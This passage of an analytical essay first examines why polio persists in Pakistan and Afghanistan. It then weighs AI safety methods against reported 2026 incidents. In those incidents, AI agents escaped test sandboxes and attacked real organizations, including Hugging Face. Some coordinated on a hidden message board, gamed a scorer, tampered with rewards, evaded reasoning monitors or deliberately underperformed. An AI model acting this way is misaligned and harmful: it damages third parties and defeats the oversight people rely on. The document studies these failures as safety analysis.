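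They attributed the slowdown to lockdowns, travel restrictions and better hygiene. The simple model shows how this could happen. If R0 is 12 and 90% of people are immune, each infected person infects 0.10 × 12, or 1.2, others, and the infection spreads. If restrictions prevent a fifth of those infections, the number falls to 0.96, and the infection slowly declines although nobody has gained immunity. Once people travel and mix as before, it grows again.

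The timing of the restrictions only partly matches the fall in cases. The two countries had 140 cases in 2020, when restrictions were tightest, and case numbers stayed low in 2023, after restrictions had ended. Cases could have stayed low because a virus that survives in only a few places needs time to spread again. In Afghanistan, the end of the war in August 2021 also let vaccinators into areas that had been closed to them for years. But better vaccination does not easily explain why type 2 vaccine-derived virus nearly disappeared from both countries in the same period, even though immunity to it had fallen below 80%.

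The episode is a reason for caution about Pakistan's low total in 2026. An anonymous polio expert in Dawn's *Decline in polio cases in Pakistan during 2025* (2025) said the virus tended to recede for some years and then return. WHO's emergency committee also warned against treating the latest decline as proof that campaigns were good enough for eradication, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). Land border closures since October 2025 may have slowed the virus much as lockdowns did, but they didn't stop it from crossing, since WHO found evidence of shared transmission in the first quarter of 2026.

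### The end of house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan

In 2018 the Taliban, who were then fighting the Afghan government, banned house-to-house vaccination in areas they controlled because they feared that door-to-door visitors could help their enemies find commanders. After they took power in 2021, vaccination resumed across the country, but in the south teams mostly worked from mosques and other fixed sites. In June 2024 Afghanistan held its first nationwide house-to-house campaign in five years. That September, just before the next round, the authorities suspended vaccination. When it resumed in the autumn, they allowed only site-to-site campaigns, in which families bring their children to the vaccinators.

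In southern Afghanistan, custom keeps unrelated men out of the rooms where women and small children spend the day. A woman vaccinator can visit a home, ask how many children live there, vaccinate those present, and write down who is away so that someone can return. A man at a mosque sees only the children brought to him, so he can't tell how many are still at home. Babies are especially easy to miss because an adult has to carry them. Memish and Ahmed met a father in Kandahar who had traveled an hour to have his four-year-old son vaccinated, but many families can't afford to lose the working time.

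The Independent Monitoring Board reports that campaigns in the south reach at most 70% to 80% of children. Even if the vaccine protected every child who received it, 80% coverage would stop polio only where R0 is below 5, and estimates for poor countries go much higher. A stronger vaccine therefore couldn't solve the problem in the south unless it also reached more children. By the two-way test, this is an organizational limit, provided that someone can persuade the Taliban to change the policy.

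In July 2025 the monitors questioned the director of Afghanistan's emergency operations center, which runs the campaign. He said the government would not permit house-to-house vaccination. He also said that sending women vaccinators to Kandahar, Helmand, Uruzgan and Zabul would have "negative consequences" and that people in the south opposed even adding more vaccination sites.

Eastern Afghanistan had better results under the same national government. Teams there covered clusters of only two or three houses and kept logbooks to follow up missed children. Local elders and provincial officials supported them. Across the area from Peshawar in Pakistan to eastern Afghanistan, positive sewage samples fell from 88 in 2023 to 57 in 2024, and as of mid-2025, polio had paralyzed nobody there since February 2024. Some of this progress came before the halt to house visits, but it continued afterward.

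GPEI's partners wanted to copy the eastern system in the south. The monitors found that the central government had limited their contact with provincial officials there and various authorities had arrested vaccination teams. The east and south differ in custom and politics as well as management, so the eastern system might not work as well in Kandahar. Still, the comparison shows that a campaign can be run much better than the one in the south, even without ordinary house-to-house vaccination.

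### Whether the halt increased cases

The halt looks like a natural experiment because the authorities changed the method of vaccination but not the vaccine. A simple comparison of yearly totals suggests that the halt did no immediate harm, since Afghanistan had 25 cases in 2024 and 21 in 2025. The halt also can't explain most of the increase in 2024, because WHO had already confirmed 18 cases that year when the authorities stopped the September campaign.

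Afghanistan's polio cases fell less in 2025 than early reports suggested. The country sends samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and border closures disrupted those shipments from October 12, 2025. Early reports gave nine cases for the year, and KabulNow (2026) was still using that figure in March 2026. But by late February, WHO (2026) had already counted 16, including three people in Paktika province who had fallen ill in early October. The total is now 21, which is a fall of 16% from the previous year rather than the 64% implied by the early count.

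A laboratory in Afghanistan could have prevented much of this delay. The authorities inaugurated one in February 2024, but, according to the director, it was still not working in mid-2025.

Pakistan is a rough comparison because much of the same virus circulates there and it kept vaccinating house to house when Afghanistan halted the practice. Pakistan's cases fell by 58% in 2025. If Afghanistan's had fallen by the same share, it would have had 10 or 11 cases instead of 21. In 2026 cases fell again in Pakistan and doubled in Afghanistan. We would expect this pattern if the halt did harm, but Pakistan also improved its campaigns in those years, so the halt can't explain the whole difference.

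It could also take more than a year for the harm to appear. Suppose 90% of children under five are immune when house visits end, and only 70% of those born afterward become immune. About a fifth of the group is replaced each year. With an R0 of 7, the simple model gives these results:

| Time since house visits ended | Immune share of children under five | People infected by each case |
|---|---|---|
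| At the start | 90% | 0.70 |
| One year | 86% | 0.98 |
| Two years | 82% | 1.26 |

In this example, outbreaks still die out at the end of the first year, but only barely, and they grow by the end of the second. The figures are invented, but they show why a low case count in 2025 is weak evidence that the halt was harmless.

The main rival explanation is the mass return of Afghans from Pakistan and Iran. Pakistan began large-scale expulsions in late 2023, and more than two million people returned from the two countries in 2025 alone. Returnees from Pakistan could have brought the virus. Iran has no endemic polio, but families from either country could have brought unvaccinated children into crowded settlements. Health workers tried to reduce the risk by vaccinating arrivals of all ages at the western border.

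The returns explain the rise in 2024 better than the halt to house visits does, because they began about a year before it. Both explanations fit 2026. Several of that year's cases were in Herat, which lost its house visits with the rest of the country and is also where many people enter from Iran. Others were in Helmand, Kandahar and Uruzgan in the south, where campaigns had long been missing children. Genetic tests could help distinguish between the two explanations. If most of the 2026 strains descended from virus already circulating in southern Afghanistan, the epidemic could have happened without new infections from Pakistan.

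The program also lost about 2,000 regional staff who worked to persuade communities to accept vaccination, and in August 2025 an earthquake damaged clinics and roads in Kunar and Nangarhar provinces. By July 2026 Nangarhar, in the east, had polio cases again. The halt to home visits probably made the 2026 epidemic worse, since teams miss more children when they cannot go door to door, but the yearly totals cannot show how much of the increase it caused. The halt changed less in the south, where fixed sites were already the usual method.

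### Unreached children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa

Pakistan's most difficult area is the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a northwestern province where the Pakistani Taliban and other armed groups operate. WHO estimates that campaigns there miss about 250,000 children, mainly because of insecurity. Three of Pakistan's first four cases in 2026 were there.

The 250,000 unreached children hardly affect Pakistan's national figures because they make up only about 0.6% of the national target. In December 2025 the country's campaign reported vaccinating 44.6 million of its target of 45.4 million children, or just over 98%. That is above even the 97% immunity threshold for an R0 of 30. But one dose may not make a child immune, and the unreached children live close enough together to keep the virus circulating.

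An earlier ban nearby shows how much access can matter. In June 2012 a militant commander in North Waziristan, now part of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, banned polio vaccination until the United States stopped its drone strikes. Militants in South Waziristan imposed a similar ban, and the two bans kept more than 200,000 children from being vaccinated. In 2014 Pakistan had 306 cases, over half of them in the tribal areas along the border. An army offensive that summer drove about a million people out of North Waziristan, and health workers vaccinated families as they left. Pakistan's cases fell to 54 in 2015.

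The vaccine had not suddenly improved, so better access explains much of the fall in cases. But the government was also improving its management in those years, and cases can also fall when an epidemic ends naturally.

According to the Independent Monitoring Board, the current program divides southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa into three kinds of area. About 71% of the population lives where vaccinators have good access but often do poor work, 20% where local people lead the vaccination, and 9% where teams still need to negotiate house-to-house access. Insecurity is therefore a poor excuse for bad campaigns in most of the region.

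Where local people led the work, they reached 83% of the missed children in previously inaccessible places. They used their relationships with influential residents and kept security forces less visible. This is an organizational success, but it depends on armed groups tolerating the vaccinators. Pakistani officials told the monitors in July 2026 that insecurity in the region was still their biggest obstacle, according to State of Children's *Insecurity Hampers Polio Campaign, Watchdog Told*. They had an interest in blaming insecurity instead of their own management. WHO agrees with them about access but also finds the quality of campaigns there inconsistent.

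### The CIA's vaccination ruse

In 2011 the CIA recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad. The CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a house there and wanted DNA from the children inside. The team started in a poorer part of town to make the drive look genuine, then moved on without giving people all the doses they needed. It apparently failed to get the DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the CIA's role in the drive in July.

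The drive had nothing to do with polio, but it gave the Taliban a true story to use against all vaccinators. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) measured the effect by comparing children who reached vaccination age before and after the news, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. Comparing districts helps remove changes that affected the whole country, such as a vaccine shortage. If the districts would otherwise have followed similar trends, any extra decline in vaccination where Islamist parties had more support is an effect of the news and the Taliban's use of it.

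Vaccination rates fell by 12% to 20% for each additional standard deviation of support for Islamist parties (a standard deviation is a typical district's distance from the average). In a district where 60 of every 100 children would normally have been vaccinated, a fall of that size would leave about 7 to 12 more unvaccinated.

The study shows that the affair reduced vaccination, but it cannot separate the effect of the CIA's operation from that of the propaganda that followed. Because it compares districts with one another, it doesn't measure any loss of trust that was equal everywhere. It also doesn't show that the operation caused the 2014 epidemic. Pakistan's cases fell from 198 in 2011 to 58 in 2012, before the militants' bans had their full effect.

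GPEI could only try to repair this damage, which better-managed campaigns could not have prevented. In January 2013 the deans of 12 American public health schools protested to President Barack Obama. In 2014 the White House said that the CIA would no longer use vaccination programs as cover, but Pakistani villagers had no way to check that promise.

### Attacks and rumors

In December 2012, gunmen killed nine people working on polio vaccination in Pakistan within a few days. Pakistani officials say more than 200 polio workers and police guards have been killed there since the 1990s. In Afghanistan, attackers killed eight vaccinators in one day in February 2022, after the Taliban had taken power.

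Killings reduce vaccination because officials cancel or shorten campaigns, experienced workers leave, and those who remain have good reason to hurry. Pakistan protects many teams with police, but militants also target the police. Police presence can also make a health visit look like a government raid, so local programs in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa tried to keep security forces out of sight, although this leaves vaccinators with less protection if negotiations fail.

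Many of the workers are women, since they can enter homes that men can't. Memish and Ahmed write that families trust these workers, and that the workers should have safe conditions and a say in how campaigns are designed. A vaccinator who has talked to the same mothers for years probably knows better than a provincial manager why a particular household refuses vaccinators.

Distrust can also spread through rumor. In April 2019 a rumor spread through Peshawar that polio drops had made schoolchildren ill. Parents rushed thousands of children to hospitals, and a crowd burned a clinic. A video that circulated during the panic showed a man telling apparently healthy boys to pretend to be ill. The government suspended the campaign, and refusals increased. Pakistan had 147 cases that year, though the virus was already spreading before the rumor began.

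### Boycotts used for bargaining

Some families refuse the vaccine to press demands on the government, not because they believe rumors about it. Communities in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa have announced that they will not accept polio drops until the government builds a road, supplies electricity or releases detained relatives. The Independent Monitoring Board lists community boycotts and lack of access among the reasons campaigns missed more than 100,000 children in the south of the province in 2025.

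Boycotts work because officials want the vaccination more than residents do. Provincial leaders must answer to the prime minister and foreign donors for every missed district. Residents may see polio as rare and the lack of clean water as a daily problem. By refusing vaccination, they give up something that seems of little value to them and get the attention of officials who had ignored them. Memish and Ahmed acknowledge that repeated campaigns frustrate families who lack other basic services.

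If officials give in to one village, they may encourage the next to make demands, but refusing leaves the children unprotected. It would be better to provide basic services whether or not anyone threatens a boycott. Pakistan's plan for 2025 and 2026 includes nutrition, water and sanitation in areas where access is difficult. These services might also reduce infection directly, and the monitors criticized Pakistan for giving hygiene too little priority. Providing them is a large task, however. In neighboring Baluchistan, primary health care reaches less than half of the people it should serve.

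When communities refuse polio vaccination to press for demands such as a new road or a prisoner's release, more leaflets about vaccine safety won't end the refusal. Polio managers can't meet these demands, so the remedy has to come from the ordinary work of government.

### False records and campaigns that do not improve

In December 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation based partly on internal WHO documents. According to the version carried by PBS, *The world nearly beat polio*, the documents described false vaccination records, untrained relatives filling in for health workers, and vaccinators who didn't know how to keep doses cold. Some workers reported using more vials than they had received. In Kandahar in 2017, local authorities and others interfered in choosing vaccinators, and some of those chosen were underage or couldn't read. The Arab News version adds that a team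 in Nawzad, also in Afghanistan, covered only half of its area.

WHO's own officials had found these problems and reported them to senior managers, so the campaign's system for detecting failures worked at least some of the time. The documents don't show how common the failures were across both countries, but each kind can make coverage look better than it is. If a worker throws away ten doses, recording ten vaccinations is worse than leaving the form blank, because the children are then listed as protected rather than missed and the office has no reason to send anyone back.

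India's smallpox program had to check its searches independently because supervisors' reports were unreliable, and Pakistan does the same for its polio campaigns. Surveyors examine a small sample of children in an area and pass or fail the campaign there. The share of areas that passed was higher in May 2025 than in 2024. The prime minister has since ordered monitoring by independent organizations.

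Better measurement has not always led to better work. The Independent Monitoring Board examined results from 435,747 local campaigns in Pakistan over ten years. It counted how often a campaign missed a larger share of children than the previous one in the same place.

| Area | Worse than the previous campaign, last 10 years | Last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| All Pakistan | 44% | 48% |
| Baluchistan | 46% | 47% |
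| Punjab | 44% | 50% |
| Sindh | 49% | 52% |
| Southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 47% | 40% |
| Rest of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa | 45% | 45% |

Managers are supposed to review each vaccination campaign and correct its faults before the next one. If they learned nothing and quality varied at random, about half of campaigns would still be better than the one before. Pakistan's recent share is close to half. An excellent program that had stopped improving would also score about 50%, but Pakistan still had widespread virus, so it had plenty left to improve. Southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, the most dangerous region, had the highest recent share of campaigns that improved on the previous one.

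Managers in Afghanistan had even less reason to improve. The monitors found that the authorities received substantial money to lead the program "no matter how badly" they ran it, and that some people regarded polio as "an economy". The emergency center's director complained that an international employee cost $10,000 to $20,000 a month, compared with about $3,000 for an Afghan who would understand the country better. Both complaints may be justified. Replacing foreign staff could save money, but they may find it easier to report failures where local people fear retaliation. The monitors noted that this fear was growing and that the authorities restricted independent monitoring.

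### What the monitors concluded

In its September 2025 report, the Independent Monitoring Board blamed politics more than technology for Afghanistan's lack of progress. It wrote, "There is currently no viable plan for zero transmission in south Afghanistan." It still thought the long-term goal should be house-to-house vaccination, with smaller improvements wherever local officials would allow them. In Pakistan, it found strong commitment among national leaders but uneven campaigns at lower levels.

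According to Dawn, the board warned that traditional methods were producing diminishing returns and wanted responsibility for the two countries to move to WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region. The move might give governments in the region more influence over the Taliban than officials in Geneva have, but it would not by itself give vaccinators permission to enter homes in Kandahar. GPEI welcomed the board's report and said it was planning changes to use its limited money better and reach children in difficult areas.

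A year later the board's assessment of Pakistan had improved. GPEI's notice of the 25th report, published in autumn 2026, describes "encouraging progress in Pakistan" and a shift of the epidemic toward Afghanistan. In June, GPEI's technical advisers had reached a similar view, crediting good vaccination campaigns with helping to suppress the virus around Peshawar and Quetta. Both places had long been centers of infection, so if the progress lasts, it will be strong evidence that organization was the main limit there.

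The advisers were less satisfied with southern Afghanistan. GPEI's *Technical Advisory Group sets priorities and benchmarks to end polio* reports that they called for a rapid review of methods there, with as much house-to-house vaccination as possible, better fixed sites where it was not possible, and a stronger role for women workers. Except for better fixed sites, these are largely the changes that the director of the Afghan program had told the monitors his government would not accept.

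### What "vaccine hesitancy" covers

Many children go unvaccinated for reasons other than "vaccine hesitancy", which people often blame for polio's survival. The term suggests a parent who has been offered the vaccine and is unsure about it. NDTV's *India Eradicated Polio 15 Years Ago, Pakistan Still Struggles To Eliminate Virus* reports that Pakistani health officials also blame migration, insecurity and patchy routine vaccination. These causes require different remedies, several of which are controlled by people outside the polio program.

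| Why a child is unvaccinated | What could help | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| The team never came, or the child was away | Better lists and return visits | Polio managers |
| Someone falsified the record | Independent checks and repeat campaigns | Polio managers |
| The family fears that the drops are harmful | Visits from people the family trusts | Polio managers, with local leaders |
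| The family suspects vaccinators of spying | A lasting separation of health work from intelligence work | Governments, including foreign ones |
| The community is bargaining for services | Roads, power, clinics and water | Provincial and national government |
| Armed groups threaten vaccinators | Local agreements, or an end to the conflict | Armed groups and the state |
| The authorities forbid house visits or women vaccinators | Smaller vaccination sites for now, and a change of policy | The Taliban |

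Polio managers could do a great deal about the first three causes, and Pakistan's recent progress suggests that some of them have. The other four are organizational in the sense that better access, trust or cooperation would let the existing vaccine work. Calling them failures of organization, though, can suggest that a better manager could fix them. A campaign director may be able to negotiate a few days' truce with a local commander, but ending the conflict in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa or changing the Taliban's rules about women would take a political settlement that no health program can make on its own.

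A better vaccine could make such a settlement less necessary in some places. A district that needs twelve rounds of a weak vaccine also needs twelve periods of safe access. If one dose protected nearly every child who received it, a single truce might be enough, provided vaccinators reached nearly every child before it ended.

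## AI safety methods that exist and how far developers use them

The argument's fourth premise is that AI safety is like smallpox and polio in the respects that matter. This is true only if developers already have methods that work and are failing to use them. The best evidence on this comes from 2026, when AI models from several companies broke into other organizations' computers during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, then published accounts of which precautions were missing and which were inadequate.

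*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the broadest review of the field, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Technical safeguards are improving but still have significant limitations, according to a summary of the report by the research institute IISD. An update to the previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), noted that it was often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

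The table sorts the main methods into three groups. A method counts as proven here if someone has measured a large reduction in harmful behavior on recent models. This is a weaker standard than a vaccine trial must meet, and most of the measurements come from the companies that develop the models.

| Method | What it involves | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on released models | Separate programs block dangerous requests and actions | Proven and widely used by leading developers |
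| Isolation of tests | The model runs on computers with no route to the internet | Proven but unevenly used |
| Live monitoring | A program watches what the model does and can stop it | Proven but unevenly used |
| Checks on training tasks | Engineers remove tasks that reward cheating | Proven but unevenly used |
| Alignment training | Developers train the model to respect limits without outside control | Not yet proven on the most capable models |
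| Alignment tests | Testers try to predict whether a model will misbehave in use | Not yet proven on the most capable models |
| Reading a model's reasoning | Monitors check the text a model writes while working on a problem | Not yet proven on the most capable models |

### Filters on released models

Leading developers put filters, called classifiers, on the models they sell. Anthropic's classifiers check users' requests to its Claude models and the models' responses, and block prohibited activity such as writing malicious software. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites three leading developers that had recently applied enhanced safeguards.

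Some of the best evidence for these filters comes from tests run without them. Developers switch the filters off to measure how dangerous a model could be, and several models attacked real targets during such tests. Anthropic later checked its filters against the records of three incidents and found that one set would have blocked all three and another would have blocked two. The effect is large, though Anthropic inferred it from records rather than measuring it in a trial.

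Even a proven filter protects only the conversations it runs on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on some of its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This was a clear organizational failure, because the company was already using the filters elsewhere. Filters also offer little protection when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, since users can run it without them.

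Use of safety methods varies much more across the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. The institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for slower AI development, asks outside experts to do the grading.

| Area | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Current harms | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | 2 of 9 |
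| Existential safety | D+ | 6 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | B | 4 of 9 |
| Information sharing | B+ | 0 of 9 |

Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (2026) with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. The index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in practice. Within a month of the index's publication, the top two companies had disclosed that their models had attacked real organizations.

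### Isolation, monitoring and training tasks

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests built by a partner company. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and gave them access.

Anthropic did not notice for months. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest of these incidents happened in April and that the company began reviewing its records only on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic then found a fourth incident, from January.

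Other companies had the same problem. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a Meta model that reached the internet because of another misconfigured test, and a Google model that broke into three companies in May. Google disclosed those attacks in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The list includes no incidents from xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, but that is weak evidence that their models behaved better, because companies that don't search their records will find few incidents.

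In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of records afterward. It now asks its partners to do the following:

- Cut off internet access by default and confirm this before every test.
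- Check that each task has a solution, since models that can't finish a task often look for another way to do it.
- Tell the model which systems it may and may not touch.
- Monitor every run and stop any that goes outside those limits.

Most of this is ordinary good practice in computer security. The live monitor was new, but Anthropic built a preliminary version within about a month. In Anthropic's tests, its live monitors reliably detected the behavior seen in the incidents.

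If each safety layer fails once in 100 attempts, three layers would let through one attempt in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), provided that the layers fail independently. That condition is hard to meet with AI. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to the same mistaken conclusion, that the targets were simulated.

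Checking training tasks can prevent some misbehavior before a model is tested. Developers train models partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks. If a task has a flaw that lets a model earn the reward by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was creating tasks faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. In some other cases its automated system had flagged a bad task, but a human reviewer dismissed the warning.

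To test how much flawed tasks matter, Anthropic also trained one of its larger models on 80 real tasks that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. The model misbehaved less before this training. Since only the training had changed, the experiment is good evidence that flawed tasks can cause dangerous behavior. It can't show how much harm a small share of flawed tasks does in ordinary training, because this model was trained only on flawed ones.

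### Alignment training and alignment tests

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model's behavior doesn't match what its developers intend. It later withdrew that judgment. Its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and investigators had at first taken those statements at face value.

The company's later assessment found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and would risk harm to finish a task. In its most troubling case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

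Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But isolation would not have helped in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorized actions there. Developers can't rely on isolation outside the laboratory, because they sell these models for work that often needs an internet connection.

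Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious. The company searched about 141,000 runs and found six involved in the three incidents disclosed in July, or roughly one in 23,500. At that rate, 1,000 test runs would have a 96% chance of missing the problem. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to do serious harm about 80% of the time, so two runs of that test would probably have been enough to reveal it. Anthropic had never tried a test that included both mixed signals about whether the targets were real and a task with no permitted solution. One run of the right test would have been much more useful than more runs of the old ones, but testers had no reliable way to identify the right test.

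A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the experts' review, lists this among its critical findings. According to the news digest AIAIAI.FYI (*AI safety*), OpenAI said in early December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

Alignment training helps. In the simulated incident, two newer Anthropic models behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports similar progress for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehavior about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But a 30% rate of harmful behavior is still far too high for a system with access to other people's computers.

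OpenAI's decision to shelve the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, is the best example of a technical limit. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. OpenAI had run the tests, and its managers acted on the results even though they had planned an October release. Better organization could keep the model off the market but not make it behave reliably. The case would be weaker evidence of a technical limit if a few more months of training with existing methods solved the problem.

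Researchers are working on better methods. Anthropic has reported encouraging results from using Claude to develop its own alignment fixes. But the experiment covered fairly narrow failures, and the company did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer, so monitors may catch a plan before the model carries it out. This method looked secure for a time. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a study from March in which OpenAI gave 13 models simple instructions about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. The models mostly failed to follow them, which suggested that they could not easily hide what they were doing.

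Six months later this was less reassuring. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control its written reasoning, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical documentation on a "substantial decrease" in how easily monitors can follow the model's reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, which makes tests of dangerous abilities less reliable.

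Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules. But the results mean that a company could run the same monitor just as carefully and get less protection from it with each new model.

### Where the Hugging Face incident belongs

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. Copies of the models were working as agents that could run software on their own. They escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, although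 they should have had no contact with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

There is a strong case that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents during internal tests was an organizational failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the company had not extended its product safeguards to all its internal tests. Using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

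That last claim is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had studied the incident and then made the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. In late May, staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm, and investigators traced the activity to the same kind of test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on duty advised that the activity did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

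OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a June 27 alert at the highest level would probably have stopped the test two weeks before the attack.

Part of the problem was technical. OpenAI found that cheating and probing of its systems had increased while it was training the model mainly responsible, and that the training had rewarded some of this behavior. The agents also used security flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. Some of their tasks may have had no solution. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's designers had already warned that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could have reduced this risk without new science.

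OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was the agents' search for answers online, but METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

By the two-way test, better organization and better technology could each have prevented this incident. OpenAI already had safeguards that would very probably have exposed the attack or made it much smaller, and a model that stayed within its task would not have attacked anyone. Some agents refused to take part. But the hundredfold reduction would not have made prevention nearly certain. Seven attackers instead of 700 could still have done serious damage, and agents on the message board recruited others. The organizational remedy was available immediately, but nobody yet knows how to build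 a model that always stays within its task.

### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" is what a developer gives up in money, speed or capability by using a safety method. A high tax would explain why companies leave good methods unused. No developer has published a full account of this tax, but the incidents produced some figures.

| Safety measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Anthropic undid training that had taught a model to cheat | Three days of training |
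| Anthropic stopped changes to its training tasks | About a month |
| Anthropic paused higher-risk training tasks | Several weeks |
| Anthropic moved product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 people |
| METR used computing credits from OpenAI for its investigation | About $400,000 |

OpenAI paused part of its training too, and it describes "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It now monitors all of Astra's tool use, which it says takes a significant amount of computing, but its safety overview gives no figure.

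Making a model safer does not always make it less useful. OpenAI reports that Astra handles dangerous requests more safely than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Many of the precautions missing in July would have taken little effort. Telling a model not to use the internet takes one sentence, and checking that a connection is closed takes far less work than investigating a break-in. Companies more likely left these precautions out because they treated internal tests as less dangerous than products and gave them less attention.

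Keeping models' reasoning readable may put developers at a greater disadvantage in the future. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a more efficient design that lets a model do more of its work without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the example it set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that even if OpenAI goes no further in this direction, "others might". If they do, a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable would have to spend more than its rivals for the same performance or accept a weaker model.

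### Pledges to pause

Competition also affects what companies promise. Anthropic had pledged not to continue developing more capable models without adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Under the new version, it would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

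Reviewers for the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as Anthropic had, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Yet the companies paused more in 2026 than these changes would suggest. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing most of its capable models after a model got around security controls to reach the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14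 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

The delay is a setback, but only a partial one. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety, and more than 100 other employees are following.

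Anthropic made this decision less than two weeks after its initial public offering raised more than $81 billion. The day before the offering, critics published a statement about the risks the company was taking. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), whose organization led the effort, report in *AISN #86* that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. Shareholders could make future delays harder, since they now bear part of the cost.

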